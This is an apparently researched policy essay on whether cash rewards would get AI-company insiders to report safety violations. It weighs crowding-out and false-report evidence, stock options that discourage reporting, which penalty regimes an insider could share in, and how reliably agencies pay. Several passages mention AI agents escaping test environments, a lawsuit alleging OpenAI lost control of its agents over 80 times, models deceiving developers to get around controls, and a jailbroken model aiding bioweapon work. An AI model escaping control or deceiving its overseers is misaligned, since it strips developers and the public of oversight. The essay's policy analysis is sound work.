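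The experiment made the reward look better than it would in practice. The employee received it automatically, within about an hour, and risked only $2.50. An AI researcher might risk several hundred thousand dollars a year for a payment that may never come. The students also had no continuing relationship with their manager. Butler and colleagues describe another experiment, by Abbink and Wu, in which rewards and amnesty for whistleblowers strongly deterred bribery between strangers but deterred it much less when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, as colleagues do.

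Other experiments also find that money increases reporting, but their results on crowding out are mixed. Butler and colleagues cite one by Schmolke and Utikal in which even modest rewards had an effect, and one by Breuer on tax evasion that found little crowding out. A 2023 review by Wallmeier describes the evidence on crowding out as conflicting. Beri and Baker rely on that review and conclude that the benefits of rewards still seem to outweigh the drawbacks.

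If most people who know about wrongdoing stay silent, rewards can increase the number of reports even if they put some people off. Suppose 100 insiders know about a violation and ten would report it without payment. If a reward puts off two of those ten, it needs to persuade only three of the other 90 to produce more reports overall. But some reports are more valuable than others, and the two people lost could be the safety researchers who understand the problem best and whose evidence a regulator would most trust.

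Letting people refuse the money doesn't fully solve this, because once a reward exists, colleagues may assume that anyone who reports is after it. A donation might work better. Kelly, Lennard and Tian tested prosocial rewards, which benefit others instead of the whistleblower, in the setting of a company's internal reporting programme. These rewards made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash did. There was weak evidence that prosocial rewards worked partly by making reporting seem more moral, but cash had no such effect. An AI programme could let whistleblowers direct some or all of an award to a charity before their names become known. This would suit people who are uncomfortable being paid, but it wouldn't help someone who needs the money to replace a salary.

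### False reports

Less than 30% of the False Claims Act lawsuits in Dey and colleagues' data ended in a settlement. In an earlier version of the study, they wrote that this raised the concern that cash rewards trigger many meritless allegations. But we can't tell from the low overall rate whether paying more makes the problem worse, because that depends on the additional lawsuits that larger rewards attract.

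Dey and colleagues found that the share of lawsuits that settled rose by 3% when rewards were larger. Suppose 30 out of 100 lawsuits settle, and a larger reward attracts seven more. If all seven are worthless, the share falls to 28%. If the 3% is a relative increase, the share rises to about 31%, which means about 33 of the 107 lawsuits settle, three more than before. The Justice Department also investigated cases in the affected courts for 36.5% longer, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that the information was more valuable.

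Some of the improvement may have another cause. By removing the department's veto, the Ninth Circuit made some settlements easier to reach regardless of the merit of the case. Dey and colleagues note that the department could also have become more likely to join cases there to prevent collusion between whistleblowers and companies. Their evidence is therefore stronger on the number of lawsuits than on their quality, but it does not support the fear that most of the additional cases are junk.

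A False Claims Act case needs a lawyer and a court filing, which discourages people with nothing to report. Tips to an agency have no such filter. Beri and Baker note that the SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to only 47 people. Many of the unrewarded tips may have been true but too minor or too poorly documented to lead to a case, and others may earn awards later. Still, an AI programme that accepted tips by web form should expect a caseload more like the SEC's than the courts'.

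In the earlier version of Dey and colleagues' study, about half of the whistleblowers had told their company before contacting the authorities, and larger rewards did not reduce that share either. Among the drug-industry insiders whom Kesselheim and colleagues interviewed, 18 of 22 had first tried to fix the problem internally. These findings are reassuring for AI companies that worry about losing early warnings, although none of these studies covers complaints that the company resolved and the authorities never heard about.

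### Shares as a reason to stay silent

AI companies already give their employees a financial incentive that can work against reporting. Stock options give employees the right to buy shares at a set price, so they become more valuable as the share price rises, and exposing a fraud usually makes the price fall. In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether companies that shareholders had accused of misreporting their finances used stock options to keep ordinary staff quiet.

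The study's sample covered 663 companies that faced litigation over misreporting between 1996 and 2011, according to Fortune (2017). They issued 14% more options to employees during the periods of alleged misreporting. Companies where an employee blew the whistle had granted options worth an average of 1.37% of their shares during the violation, compared with 2.44% at companies that avoided whistleblowing, according to Posner's (2016) summary.

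One other possible explanation is that a company with an inflated share price finds options a cheap way to pay people, whether or not it wants their silence. Sloan (2016), who discussed the paper in the same journal, called the evidence intriguing but "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects.

Owning shares could even encourage some people to report. *How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out the argument that shareholders benefit in the long run if someone stops a fraud before it grows, so executives with shares should be more willing to report it. The same paper cites Call and colleagues, and an experiment with unrestricted stock, as evidence of the opposite effect. An AI employee who wants to protect the company's long-term value would have a better reason to warn a manager than to contact a regulator.

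Employees who hold equity could lose a substantial amount by reporting, even if the company never retaliates. Dyck and colleagues found that share prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the first exposure of a fraud. A fall of that size would have reduced the value of Kokotajlo's equity by $340,000, on the low estimate. If we again assume a 30% chance of being paid after five years, an award would have to be nearly $1.7 million to offset that loss alone.

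The comparison is rough, because fraud inflates a share price directly, so its exposure should reduce the price more than news of a skipped safety test would. But anti-retaliation law offers no remedy when the employee's shares lose value this way, because nobody has punished the employee. The loss also falls on every colleague who owns shares, which could make them angrier with the person who reported.

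### Which AI insiders a reward could persuade

Most of this research concerns people who earned far less than an AI researcher. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowers could expect about $140,000 from a False Claims Act case, or roughly three years' salary for a rank-and-file employee. That is about three months' pay for an Anthropic engineer, based on self-reported figures. Three years' pay for the same engineer would be nearly $1.7 million, and the Justice Department's maximum fixed award of $30,000 would be less than three weeks' pay.

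Their estimate of what whistleblowers lose is also hard to apply to AI. They compared up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues and found that the whistleblowers' income was about $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower, even ten years later. The expected reward easily covers a loss of that size. However, they inferred income from the median in each person's neighbourhood, so an AI engineer who had to give up $250,000 a year in unvested shares but stayed in the same house would appear to have lost nothing.

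People like Kokotajlo would probably report without a reward, though the money could still cover their legal fees and replace some of their income. Someone who thinks the regulator will ignore a report needs evidence that it has acted on earlier ones, and a larger award won't provide that. For a researcher on a temporary visa, permission to stay in the country may matter more than a payment years later.

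A reward is also unlikely to persuade senior staff who hold tens of millions of dollars in shares, unless the company faces an enormous penalty. Some of them may already have sold enough to retire on, and can afford to report without a reward. People who took part in the wrongdoing may care more about avoiding prosecution than about money, as five of the 26 drug-industry whistleblowers did, and many programmes reduce or refuse their awards.

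Rewards are most promising for people who are already worried, have good evidence, and can't afford to lose their jobs. An engineer two years out of university may earn a high salary but have student debt, few vested shares and a whole career ahead. A seven-figure award with a good chance of payment could change that person's decision, while $30,000 probably wouldn't. A smaller sum could be enough for a contractor who tests models for an hourly wage, or for a former employee who has already sold their shares. But contractors often see only one part of a company's work, and a former employee's evidence becomes more dated with each new model.

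## Whether the law gives an AI insider a penalty to share in

An award paid as a percentage of a fine reaches seven figures only if the fine is at least several million dollars. None of the main AI laws gives insiders a share of the penalties, so an insider who wants a reward today has to show that a safety problem is also a fraud on investors, commodity traders or the government.

### Misleading investors about safety

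The SEC can act if a company lies to investors about dangerous models, although the agency doesn't regulate the models themselves. The lie must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider the truth important. Suppose a developer tells investors that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, and an engineer has emails showing that managers skipped the tests on two models to meet a deadline. The SEC could build a case on those emails. The case would be much weaker if the company had promised only to "take safety seriously", because courts usually consider such phrases too vague to mislead anyone.

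Private companies also have to tell the truth when they sell shares. *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee*, a guide from Stephen Kohn's law firm, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says that the SEC programme may cover a private company that has filed a Form D, the notice of a share sale exempt from full registration. The form is useful evidence of a sale, but fraud in a private sale is illegal even if the company never filed one. In April 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with fraudulently raising more than $42 million. The SEC alleged that he told investors AI completed the app's purchases when contract workers were making them by hand.

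The firm's list of reportable violations includes "underlying safety concerns", but a safety concern is not necessarily a violation. A company with a frightening test result breaks securities law only if it misleads investors about the result or fails to disclose it when it has a duty to.

Insiders can also report an agreement meant to stop them from reporting. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers argued in a letter to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Such a tip doesn't require anyone to prove anything about a model. But the penalties vary widely. J.P. Morgan's brokerage paid $18 million in 2024 over agreements with its clients, enough for an award of $1.8 million to $5.4 million. Monolith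 Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 in 2023 over its severance agreements, which is too little for any award.

The SEC must also choose to bring the case. In February 2025 it set up a unit to pursue fraud involving new technologies, including AI. But by March 2026 it had brought only one AI-related fraud case under its current chairman, Paul Atkins, and had lost interest in enforcing Rule 21F-17, according to the law firm Debevoise. The firm adds that the time limit for fraud cases will outlast the current administration, so the SEC could still punish companies later for misleading investors today.

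Even a successful case may produce too little money for a whistleblower reward. In March 2024, two investment advisers paid a combined $400,000 in the SEC's first cases about exaggerated AI claims.

### What stock market listings change

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models, had listed in June. Google's parent company and Meta have been public for years. OpenAI is still private and has delayed its expected listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

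Before a developer goes public, it makes many of its promises to large investors in confidence, so a safety engineer may never learn what they were. A listed company must publish quarterly and annual reports, which its chief executive and chief financial officer must certify. It must also disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material. An engineer who knows that someone has stolen a model's weights can check whether the company has told its shareholders.

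Listed companies protect themselves by warning investors about many risks. Investors will struggle to claim that a company deceived them about weak safeguards if it warned that those safeguards might fail. But a warning can mislead investors if the event has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent, for describing privacy failures as a possible risk after it had discovered that a software bug had exposed users' data. An AI company would be in a similar position if it told investors that its agents could escape from a test environment when some already had.

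Materiality may be harder to prove at a very large company, because a skipped test that alarms a safety researcher might not change shareholders' view of the company. At its offer price of $83 a share, for example, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion on its outstanding shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

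Safety failures may now matter more to investors, however. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. He wants a judge to make the company give up any profits from practices he considers risky, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Shareholders would want to know about a hidden incident that could lead to a similar demand.

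A listing also gives some employees a new reason to delay a tip. The Tech Portal reports that most of Anthropic's existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, although employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. If a tip becomes public before the restriction ends, the share price may fall while the employee still holds at least 90% of their shares. An employee who sells first because of what they know risks an insider trading charge.

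### Commodities and government contracts

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) runs a reward programme similar to the SEC's, with the same 10% to 30% range. It covers fraud and manipulation in commodities and in contracts based on them, including by private companies that trade in these markets, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto. An AI developer could fall under it by manipulating electricity prices to run its data centres more cheaply, or by lying about a trading tool it sells to futures traders. An employee who knows only that a model could help someone build a weapon would not qualify for a CFTC reward.

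The False Claims Act is more promising for insiders at companies that sell to the government. A court can order a company to pay three times the government's losses plus penalties, and the whistleblower can receive a share even if the recovery is $1 million or less. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

Suppose a developer tells a federal agency that its model passed security tests the developer never ran, and the agency overpays by $20 million as a result. Tripled damages would be $60 million. An employee who brought a successful qui tam suit would receive $9 million to $15 million if the government took over the case, and $15 million to $18 million if it didn't.

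The Justice Department has settled a comparable case outside AI. In July 2025 Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies genetic sequencing machines with security weaknesses, and the former employee who brought the suit received $1.9 million. The department argued that the company's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had exploited the weaknesses. An AI insider could make the same argument about a model that hasn't yet caused harm.

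The false statement must still have been important to the government's decision to pay. If officials knew about the missing tests and kept paying, the company has a strong defence.

### Rewards for reporting smuggled chips

Congress has come closer to creating rewards for reporting chip smuggling than for reporting AI safety problems. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would pay people who report violations of US export controls, including the smuggling of advanced AI chips to China. Senators introduced the bill in April 2025 and House members followed with their own version in November, both modelled on the SEC's whistleblower programme, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026).

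The Senate unanimously passed its version of the reward bill in May 2026, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. A House committee had approved the House version in April, as Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025) records, but the full House doesn't appear to have voted on either. Lawmakers are trying to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which they hope to pass by the end of the year, but the reward bill isn't among the three that the Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) names. Unless Congress passes the reward bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, its sponsors will have to start again. The same deadline applies to the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

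Both versions offer 10% to 30% of the fine that the government collects. The House bill as introduced requires a fine above $1 million for an award, according to PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. The Senate text, which congress.wiki (2026) reproduces, has no such minimum. A tip that led to a $400,000 fine could earn $40,000 to $120,000 under the Senate version but nothing under the House one.

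The Senate bill would also require the Commerce Department to decide within 60 days whether a report is credible, and to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. People who aren't US citizens could qualify, which matters because the crime often takes place abroad. But under the bill the department "may pay" an award, so payment would be discretionary.

The Senate text also seems to contain a drafting mistake. It describes a programme to reward information that leads to fines or the forfeiture of property, but the clause on awards mentions only fines. On a plain reading, a warehouse clerk whose tip helped agents seize $50 million of chips would get nothing unless the government also fined someone.

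*The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, expects the programme to pay for itself through new penalties, and notes that the SEC's programme helped to generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade. Chip smugglers may be harder to collect from than the companies the SEC usually fines, because they can trade through a small foreign company and abandon it when investigators arrive. A frontier developer is much easier to collect from. Anthropic, for example, held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to The Tech Portal.

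Some people at AI companies could use the programme too. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November. It can require a data centre operator to get a licence before using certain chips to supply significant computing power to a company headquartered in China. An engineer at a cloud company could report an employer that ignored this rule. But the violation would concern who was using the chips, not whether the model trained on them was dangerous.

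### How much a share of an AI penalty would be worth

Several AI laws impose safety duties and penalties, and a legislature could share those penalties with insiders. The table applies the SEC's percentages to the highest penalty under each law. It also includes the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, and California's general law against unfair competition, which Bonta is using against OpenAI.

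| Law | Highest penalty | Share for whistleblowers now | What 10% to 30% would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $150 million to $450 million, on turnover of $50 billion |
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | None | $100,000 to $300,000 per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | None | $100,000 to $300,000, then $300,000 to $900,000 |
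| FRONTIER Act (pending) | $1 million per violation per day | None in the sponsor's July summary | $100,000 to $300,000 per day |
| California unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | None | $250 to $750 per violation |

Annual turnover of $50 billion is realistic. Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal. If the fourth quarter merely equals the third, the year's total will be about $50.2 billion. A fine of 3% of that would be about $1.5 billion.

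Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists failure to publish a safety framework or report a critical safety incident among the possible violations of SB 53. The highest award for a single violation would be $300,000, or 15% of the $2 million high estimate for Kokotajlo's equity. Under an SEC-style threshold, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, a single maximum penalty of exactly $1 million would earn no award. Two maximum penalties in the same case would exceed the threshold and allow an award of up to $600,000.

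An insider facing a certain loss of $2 million would need an award of about $9.8 million, again assuming a 30% chance of being paid after five years. For a 30% share to reach that amount, California would have to collect almost $33 million, which means 33 separate violations at the maximum penalty. In Europe, a 10% share of a $98 million fine would be enough, and that fine is only about a fifteenth of the maximum in the example.

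The European Commission may never fine a company close to the maximum, since it must consider how serious the breach was and keep the fine proportionate. Still, an EU reward programme would need less new law than an American one. The AI Act already imposes safety duties, so European lawmakers would mainly have to agree to share the fines with whistleblowers. Cleary Gottlieb also describe an online tool that has let insiders report breaches anonymously to the EU's AI Office since November 2025.

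The penalty in California's case against OpenAI would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 such episodes as one violation each, the penalty would be at most $200,000, and a 30% share would be $60,000. A court could instead count misleading statements to the public, which might number in the thousands or millions. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson on appeal in 2022 at only $1,250 per violation, because the courts counted individual misleading communications about the company's pelvic mesh implants.

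Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with his office and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI developer faces. If Bonta is right, an employee with the missing records could have greatly helped his investigation, but California had no reward to offer.

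The suit relies on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisances. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent escapes and hacks another company, the developer may therefore not have to report it, and an insider who reveals the escape may not be revealing a violation of the reporting duty.

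### A grave danger that breaks no rule

LawAI describes a safety tester who finds that a model, with a little jailbreaking, gives extremely effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway. If the company hasn't lied to investors or to a government customer, the tester has no claim under the SEC's programme or the False Claims Act.

SB 53 might apply, because it penalises large developers that fail to follow their own published safety frameworks. A company that released a model with this ability would have broken the law if it had promised to withhold any such model, but might have complied if it had promised only to "consider" the risk. An insider's chance of a reward would then depend on how much the company had promised, and adding a reward to such a law would give companies another reason to promise less.

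A legislature could avoid this by writing the duty itself. It could prohibit the release of a model that fails a specified test for help with biological weapons. This is the easiest rule for an insider to apply, because the tester can compare the result with the limit. The certification that *Certified Safe* proposes would also cover models that a company uses only internally. But regulators can write tests only for dangers they have thought of, so a model could pass and still be dangerous in some other way.

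A duty to report would cover more of those unexpected dangers. US law requires manufacturers of consumer products to tell the government promptly when they learn that a product could create a substantial hazard, even if it meets every safety standard. An AI version could require developers to report any credible evidence that a model might cause mass casualties. Releasing the model might remain legal, but hiding a test result that revealed the danger would be an offence, and the tester's evidence would prove it.

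The car industry shows that a percentage award can work with this kind of duty. American law requires carmakers to report safety defects and recall the affected vehicles, and since 2015 it has allowed the government to pay employees 10% to 30% of the sanctions in large cases. Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer at Hyundai, reported in 2016 that the company was mishandling an engine fault. In 2021 he received more than $24 million, 30% of the $81 million in cash that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had paid. Without the duty to report and recall, the government would have had no such penalty to share with him.

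The broadest option is a general duty to take reasonable steps against serious known dangers, like American employers' duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. It would cover a model that passes every required test but still frightens the people who built it. However, researchers may disagree about what was reasonable, and a regulator would probably impose large fines only in the clearest cases. An employee could report a violation but would have little idea beforehand whether it would lead to a penalty.

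## Whether a promised reward will be paid

An insider who can prove a violation of a law that carries a large penalty still has to trust an agency to pay the reward. In the US, the SEC has paid hundreds of people, but several other programmes have paid very late or opened before they could pay reliably.

### The SEC's awards since 2023

The table uses US government fiscal years, which run from October to September.

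| Fiscal year | Tips | People awarded | Total awarded | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | 68 | nearly $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 24,980 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | about 26,000 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards explain some of the swings in the yearly total. One person received $279 million in 2023, and two people shared about $98 million in 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The total fell by about three-quarters in 2025, although the number of recipients barely changed.

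The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports that the agency denied claims from 275 people, nearly six for each person who received an award. The 2024 report gives the number of applications (396) and final orders (163), but not the number of people denied.

The law firm Outten & Golden (2026) links the 2025 decline to slower enforcement, after the SEC lost 17% of its staff and the new administration changed its priorities. Sean McKessy, the first head of the SEC's whistleblower office, saw reason for "cautious optimism" in the same report, according to Phillips and Cohen's *SEC Whistleblower Program Annual Report for FY 2025* (2026). SEC staff had made 82 preliminary recommendations in favour of awards during the year, so more payments were probably coming.

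The next fiscal year looked worse at first, because the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided between October and December 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* (2026). A government shutdown lasting about six weeks of that quarter may have delayed some awards. By August, Whistleblower Network News (2026) counted $88 million awarded to 25 people but complained that the average award had reached a historic low. Those figures give a mean of $3.5 million per person, well above the 2025 average, so the complaint fits the typical award better than the mean.

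The SEC then made about 40 more awards before the fiscal year ended. In November, National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026) reported the final total of more than $158 million. The commodities regulator, the CFTC, also reported paying more, according to Jarvis (2026).

The rebound is weak evidence of what will happen to someone who sends a tip today, because awards come years after the tips that earned them. According to the same November figures, the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions, down from 784 in 2023 and the fewest in more than three decades. It obtained orders for $1.095 billion, but another court had already treated $235 million of that as satisfied (SEC, 2026). If tips had helped with every case and the SEC collected all of the remaining $860 million, future awards from these cases would total $86 million to $258 million. The comparable figure for 2025, about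 $2.7 billion, would support awards of $270 million to $810 million.

A shortage of money for the awards is a smaller worry. The SEC's fund held $318.5 million at the end of September 2025, and the agency can by law refill it from new sanctions when it falls below $300 million. The fund paid whistleblowers $170 million during 2025, nearly three times the value of that year's new awards, largely because it was still paying awards from earlier years.

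### Why 47 awards from 24,980 tips is not a success rate

In 2024, 47 people received awards and 24,980 tips were submitted, a ratio of 0.19%, or about one in 530. This ratio is almost useless for estimating the chance that someone with good evidence will be paid, and an insider who took it as their own chance would have little reason to report.

Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips the SEC received in 2024, and everyone else sent fewer than 11,000. Law360's *A Look At SEC CFTCs Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024) therefore put a "significant asterisk" on the total, which was then a record. The same two people sent about 12,000 tips in 2025.

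The people who received awards in 2024 also probably sent their tips several years earlier, when the SEC received far fewer. It received about 5,200 in 2019, for example. If all 47 recipients had reported that year, the rate would be 0.9%, nearly five times as high.

Even a corrected rate would mix strong tips with worthless ones. A researcher who has the original test logs and the false statement to investors has a stronger tip than someone who distrusts a company because its share price fell. Of the 47 people paid in 2024, about 62% were insiders, and 27 had prompted the SEC to open an investigation or examination.

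The share of award claims that succeed is more useful to an insider, but it is misleading too. In 2025 the SEC decided in favour of 48 people and against 275, a success rate of about 15%. This understates the chance for a genuine source, because the SEC posts a public notice after each large case and some people who had nothing to do with the case apply. It barred five people from the programme in 2025 for repeatedly filing frivolous claims. But the 15% leaves out everyone whose good tip never led to a large enough case, because they had nothing to apply for.

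Nobody has published the chance that a good tip earns money, so an insider can only estimate it by multiplying the chances of each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-documented tip has a 50% chance of starting an investigation, and that half of such investigations end in sanctions above $1 million. The SEC then has a 60% chance of collecting the money and an 80% chance of accepting that the tip contributed. The insider's overall chance of a reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 12%, although each step is at least 50% likely. An AI insider would also have to multiply by the chance that the company has broken a securities law at all.

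### How long the SEC takes

Neither annual report gives waiting times, so the best figures are older. Zuckerman Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program* cites SEC data for 2020, when complex financial fraud and disclosure cases took an average of 34 months from opening an investigation to filing charges. A case against an AI developer for misleading its investors would probably fall into this group.

After a case succeeds, whistleblowers have 90 days to apply for an award. Lawyers in the SEC's whistleblower office ask the investigators what each applicant contributed. A panel of SEC staff then makes a preliminary decision, which the applicant can contest. The commissioners then have 30 days to ask for a further review. If the SEC refuses a claim, the applicant has 30 days to appeal to a federal court.

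The SEC's inspector general found in 2022 that whistleblowers still waited more than a year on average for a final decision on their award, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). Before late 2019, the average was nearly four years. The SEC attributes the delays to complex legal questions and to waiting for other agencies, especially when a claim includes another agency's penalty. It told Congress that it prioritizes claims that look likely to succeed (SEC, 2018).

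A 34-month investigation followed by a one-year decision takes nearly four years. That excludes any court fight with the company and the time before the SEC opens an investigation, so five years is a reasonable guess for a disputed AI case.

Senators Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced a bill in March 2025 that would set deadlines for SEC award decisions, according to Cleary Gottlieb. As of January 2026, the bill had not advanced beyond a Senate committee.

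### What went wrong at four other agencies

The IRS has had the longest delays. Congress made the agency's larger awards mandatory in 2006 but set no deadline for paying them. The IRS announced no awards under the new rules until 2011, when an accountant received $4.5 million. The average wait for these awards has recently exceeded ten years.

Much of the delay arises because the IRS must audit the taxpayer, get through any appeals and collect the money before it can pay a reward. It then usually waits until the taxpayer can no longer claim a refund, which can take another two years, because otherwise it might have to return money after paying a reward from it. Tax secrecy makes the wait harder, because for years the agency could tell whistleblowers very little about their cases. Congress required more updates in 2019, but these don't speed up audits. Many whistleblowers have to plan their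 lives for a decade without knowing whether they qualify for the guaranteed share.

The CFTC's whistleblower fund was too small for a very large award. The agency could add new penalties to the fund only when its balance was below $100 million, and the fund also paid the whistleblower office's staff. In 2021 the agency was considering an award of nearly $200 million to one person, and officials feared that it would empty the fund and force them to send staff home. Congress responded that July by creating a separate account of up to $10 million for salaries and other expenses, and the CFTC announced the award in October.

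A December 2015 law allowed awards for car industry insiders who report safety defects, and gave the Transportation Department 18 months to write the rules. The department proposed rules in April 2023 and finished them in December 2024, seven and a half years late. It faced no penalty for the delay. The department did pay Hyundai engineer Kim Gwang-ho in 2021, without final rules in place. Until that payment, an engineer deciding whether to report had no past award and no detailed conditions to go by.

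The Treasury's programme for tips about money laundering at first gave whistleblowers little assurance of payment. The law that created it took effect in January 2021 and allowed awards of up to 30%, but it set no minimum and provided no dedicated fund. A whistleblower who met every condition could still receive a token sum or have to wait for Congress to approve the spending. In December 2022, Congress added a 10% minimum and a fund financed by penalties. The Treasury had still not issued detailed rules by the end of 2024.

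### A cartel award about six months after launch

The Justice Department's Antitrust Division has shown that a new programme can pay quickly. It began offering rewards in July 2025 for tips about crimes such as price fixing and bid rigging, and announced its first award on 29 January 2026 (Mondaq, 2026). A whistleblower received $1 million for exposing a scheme to rig online auctions of used cars. The auction company EBLOCK had agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine over the scheme.

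Several things made this case easier to finish than a typical SEC case. EBLOCK had inherited the scheme by buying another company, and it cooperated once it learned of the investigation. It settled, so there was no trial or appeal. The department also didn't need a new fund, because the Postal Service already had legal authority to pay rewards. The crime does have to affect the Postal Service, but mailing documents about the scheme was enough.

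The six months run from the start of the programme, which may not be when the whistleblower reported. The process took about half a year if the tip came after the launch, and longer if investigators already had the information.

The award was about 30% of the fine, the programme's maximum, according to another Mondaq (2026) article. $1 million is 30.5% of $3.28 million, so the department either rounded up or slightly exceeded its published limit. It could have paid less, since the award was discretionary and the minimum was 15%, or $492,000. Paying the first recipient the maximum was a cheap way to advertise the programme. Omeed Assefi, the official in charge, spoke the same day of a "frenzy" of people coming forward, though he had an interest in saying so.

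One award isn't enough to show how the division treats difficult claims. The department's older programme for corporate crime has published less encouraging results. Cleary Gottlieb report that the programme received more than 300 tips in the four months after May 2025 and judged almost 40% of them worth investigating, but those figures don't show whether anyone was paid.

### Four ways a promise fails

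Some tips earn nothing because the agency never brings a case. This can happen even when the insider is honest and the agency follows all its rules, and the insider can't appeal because there is no award decision to challenge. The danger has grown at the SEC, where new cases, excluding follow-up proceedings and late filings, fell from 501 in 2023 to 235 in 2026. Officials say they are concentrating on more serious violations, so a strong tip's chances may have fallen less than the number of cases. But Legal 500's *SEC Enforcement 2026 Year In Review* (2026) reports that fewer than 7% of these cases involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. That is at most 16 cases, and employees of Anthropic, Google and Meta would need one of them to be about their employer.

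A case can also succeed without producing any money. In September 2025 the SEC approved an award for someone who had explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had not yet collected anything from the wrongdoer. Failure to collect is less likely with a rich AI developer than with a failed investment scheme.

Other insiders lose an award on technical grounds, even though their information was true. The SEC refuses claims for tips that weren't voluntary or that never reached the staff on the case. It also requires people to send it the information themselves. An AI researcher who gave documents only to a journalist would probably get nothing, even if the SEC learned about them from the article.

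Waiting too long can reduce the award. The SEC cut eight awards for unreasonable delay in 2025, up from three in 2024. In a July 2026 order, it awarded about $1 million but refused to apply its usual presumption in favour of 30% because the person had reported late, according to Outten & Golden (2026). At least 67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported the problem within a year of discovering it. AI insiders may need longer if they aren't sure what they saw was illegal, and many would want to try persuading a manager first. Reporting internally can still lead to an award. In 2024, an employee received more than $37 million after their persistence led a company to investigate itself and confess to the SEC.

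Delay reduces the value of the eventual payment, and the insider may have to sell a house or take a worse job before the money arrives, which an award can't reverse. A longer wait also leaves more time for the company to run out of money, for investigators who remember the tip to leave, and for the government to lose interest in the subject.

### When the government wants AI companies to succeed

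US presidents serve four-year terms, so a new term will begin during any five-year wait. Even an insider who trusts today's officials therefore also has to trust whoever wins the next presidential election.

Enforcement can change quickly when a new administration takes office. The SEC brought 11 cases in 2024 against people and companies that tried to stop whistleblowers from contacting it. It brought two in 2025, both before the new administration took over. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb cautions that a special investigation inflated the 2024 number. Still, a whistleblower with a restrictive exit agreement had less reason in 2025 than in 2024 to count on the SEC to act against it.

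AI safety creates a sharper conflict of interest for a government than most kinds of fraud do. A government may see leading AI companies as national assets in a contest with China. In January 2025 President Trump made it official policy to strengthen American dominance in AI, and in 2026 his White House opposed Utah's proposed safety rules. The US government also buys from several AI developers. Rewarding an insider would draw attention to a failure at a company the government wants to succeed, and a large fine would take money from that company.

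Officials could protect such a company without openly breaking a promise. They could decide that the evidence was weak, assign too few investigators, or settle for a sum below the threshold for an award. Each decision might have an innocent explanation, so an insider could hardly prove that the motive was political.

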